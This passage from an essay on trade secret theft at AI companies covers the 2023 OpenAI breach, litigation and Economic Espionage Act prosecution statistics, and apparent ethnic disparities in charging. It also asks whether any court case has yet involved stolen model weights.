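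In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and stole details of its technology from a forum where employees discussed their latest work. Executives told staff about the breach at a meeting that April, but the public did not learn of it until The New York Times reported it in July 2024. *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), The Star's reprint of that article, relies on two anonymous people familiar with the incident. They said the hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and houses its models.

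OpenAI did not tell the FBI about the hack. According to SecurityWeek's *Hacker Stole Secrets From OpenAI*, the company decided not to because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners, and because it believed he was acting alone, with no known connection to a foreign government. No court case seems to have followed.

These reasons are understandable, but they concern whether outsiders needed to be told, not how serious the loss was. Researchers' discussions of new work could be more useful to a competing AI developer than anything in Apple's hardware suit. It is also unclear how confident a company could be about a hacker's connections without asking the FBI.

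Some people inside OpenAI took the breach more seriously. Fortune (2024) reports that it prompted Leopold Aschenbrenner, a technical programme manager, to write a memo to the board arguing that OpenAI wasn't doing enough to stop foreign governments from stealing its secrets.

OpenAI noticed the hacker's theft and thought it knew roughly what kind of person was responsible, but it brought no case, so the public knows what the hacker took but not how he got in, how long he had access or how OpenAI found out. OpenAI has never had to answer those questions, whereas Google had to answer similar ones about Ding under oath.

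### How many cases are there?

Plaintiffs filed more than 1,500 trade secret suits in US federal courts in 2025, a record, according to LexisNexis. The figure covers every industry, and AI companies' share of it is unknown. It doesn't show that theft is increasing, because companies may have become better at finding copied files or more willing to sue.

Lex Machina (2026), the LexisNexis service that counted the suits, found that settlement was still the most common outcome, though less common than in other civil litigation. ABA Journal's *Record number of trade secret case filed in 2025, new report says* adds that cases now settle less often and take longer. That should eventually lead to more public testimony, but after a longer wait.

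Prosecutions under the Economic Espionage Act, which covers ordinary trade secret theft as well as espionage, are rare. *Racial Disparities in Economic Espionage Act Prosecutions* (Kim, 2021) found 190 cases against 276 people between 1996 and 2020, or about eight cases a year. Most of the defendants were charged only with theft. Prosecutors alleged that 46% of the defendants stole for people or organisations in China and 42% for American ones.

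This limits what the public can learn about security, because prosecutions, which a company cannot settle, usually reveal the most.

Even some prosecutions reveal little. Prosecutors had publicly charged 17 of Kim's defendants who were outside the reach of American courts, and their cases had involved no contested proceedings. If the accused never comes to court, the company's staff won't be cross-examined about its monitoring.

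### Does national origin affect who gets charged?

People of Chinese descent were 16% of those charged under the Act before 2009, and have been the majority since. Kim did the study with the Committee of 100, an organisation of prominent Chinese Americans, which published it. Court files don't usually record ethnic background, so the researchers estimated it from each defendant's name.

| Outcome | Western names | Asian names |
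|---|---|---|
| Not convicted, or convicted only of offences such as false statements | 11% | 26% |
| Refused bail | 1.6% | 7.5% |
| Average sentence | 12 months | 23 months |
| Justice Department issued a press release about the charges | 51% | 80% |

The sentencing gap is the weakest evidence of bias, since Kim could not control for the value of what people stole. The first row is stronger evidence, because cases should fail at roughly similar rates if prosecutors demand equally strong evidence against everyone. The difficulty of proving espionage can't explain much of the difference in failure rates, because only 11 of the 276 defendants were charged with espionage but not theft. Ding, for example, would count as convicted under Kim's method despite his acquittal on espionage.

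Still, the study's summary goes too far when it treats these defendants as "falsely accused". Kim acknowledges later in the study that prosecutors can drop charges for other reasons, such as a judge excluding key evidence. His earlier study, *Prosecuting Chinese “Spies”*, which used a random sample of 136 cases, also allowed for innocent explanations of the disparities.

The difference in press releases matters most to people who learn about these cases from the news. Even if prosecutors chose every defendant fairly, the public would hear more about those with Asian names. The Justice Department may reasonably publicise larger cases more, but this still gives the public a misleading picture of who steals trade secrets. When prosecutors charged Ding, the attorney general and the FBI director both commented publicly.

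Judge Chhabria raised the issue at an April 2025 hearing in Ding's case, saying he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the case if it had involved a different country (Eslinger, 2025, *Ex-Google Engineer Unlikely To Beat AI Trade Secrets Charges*). The remark was not a finding, and he indicated at the same hearing that he was unlikely to dismiss the espionage charges. In June 2026 he rejected Ding's separate claim that prosecutors had improperly excluded jurors of Chinese descent, according to Law360.

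The Justice Department denies that nationality drives its decisions. Casey Boome, one of Ding's prosecutors, told the jury that "it is not a crime to want to help China succeed" and that Ding's crime was taking technology that didn't belong to him, The Wire China reported.

The department had faced the same criticism over its China Initiative, a programme begun in 2018 to counter Chinese theft of American technology. Matthew Olsen (2022), then head of its national security division, ended the programme in a speech, *Countering Nation-State Threats*. He said that "genuine national security concerns" had driven the department's work, but that grouping cases under the initiative's name had helped create a "harmful perception" that the department applied a lower standard to people with ties to China. He also said that China's government stood apart from other threats in its use of espionage and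 theft.

Senator Chuck Grassley (2022) objected to ending the programme, citing the department's figure that 80% of its economic espionage prosecutions alleged conduct that would benefit the Chinese state. This is compatible with Kim's 46%, which also covers ordinary theft and private Chinese companies. Neither figure can settle the argument, because prosecutors would bring many cases involving China if China sponsored a lot of theft, but also if they looked for theft mainly among people with Chinese connections. Court files leave out the people prosecutors chose not to pursue.

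None of this makes the evidence about Google's monitoring less reliable, because pasting text into a notes app would have removed the same context whatever the employee's nationality. But if Chhabria's suspicion was right, an engineer who took the same files to a start-up in Palo Alto might have faced only a civil suit, and the public would probably know much less about how he did it. Levandowski's prosecution shows that engineers who take files to American companies are sometimes criminally charged too.

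### Has anyone gone to court over stolen weights?

As of early December 2026, no public court case appears to include a specific accusation that someone stole a frontier model's weights. xAI came closest when it listed weights among its trade secrets, but it did not specifically allege that Li took them. Apple's suit and OpenAI's counterclaims concern hardware, and Alfozan's alleged recorder captured speech.

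This is only modestly reassuring. If 4% of thefts led to a case, as in the invented example, 17 thefts of weights would still leave an even chance that none had reached a court. The real rate for weights may well be higher, since developers guard them more closely than ordinary files and would have more reason to call the FBI. If the rate were 50%, three thefts would leave only about a one-in-eight chance of no case.

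Foreign intelligence services are among those most capable of stealing weights, and their officers are unlikely to stand trial in California. Prosecutors can also keep an indictment sealed until they arrest the suspect, so there may already be cases the public doesn't know about. Cases are slow to reach court even when the suspect lives nearby. Ding was first publicly charged about 22 months after his first upload. If a theft of weights in early 2025 took as long to reach court, it would only now be becoming public.
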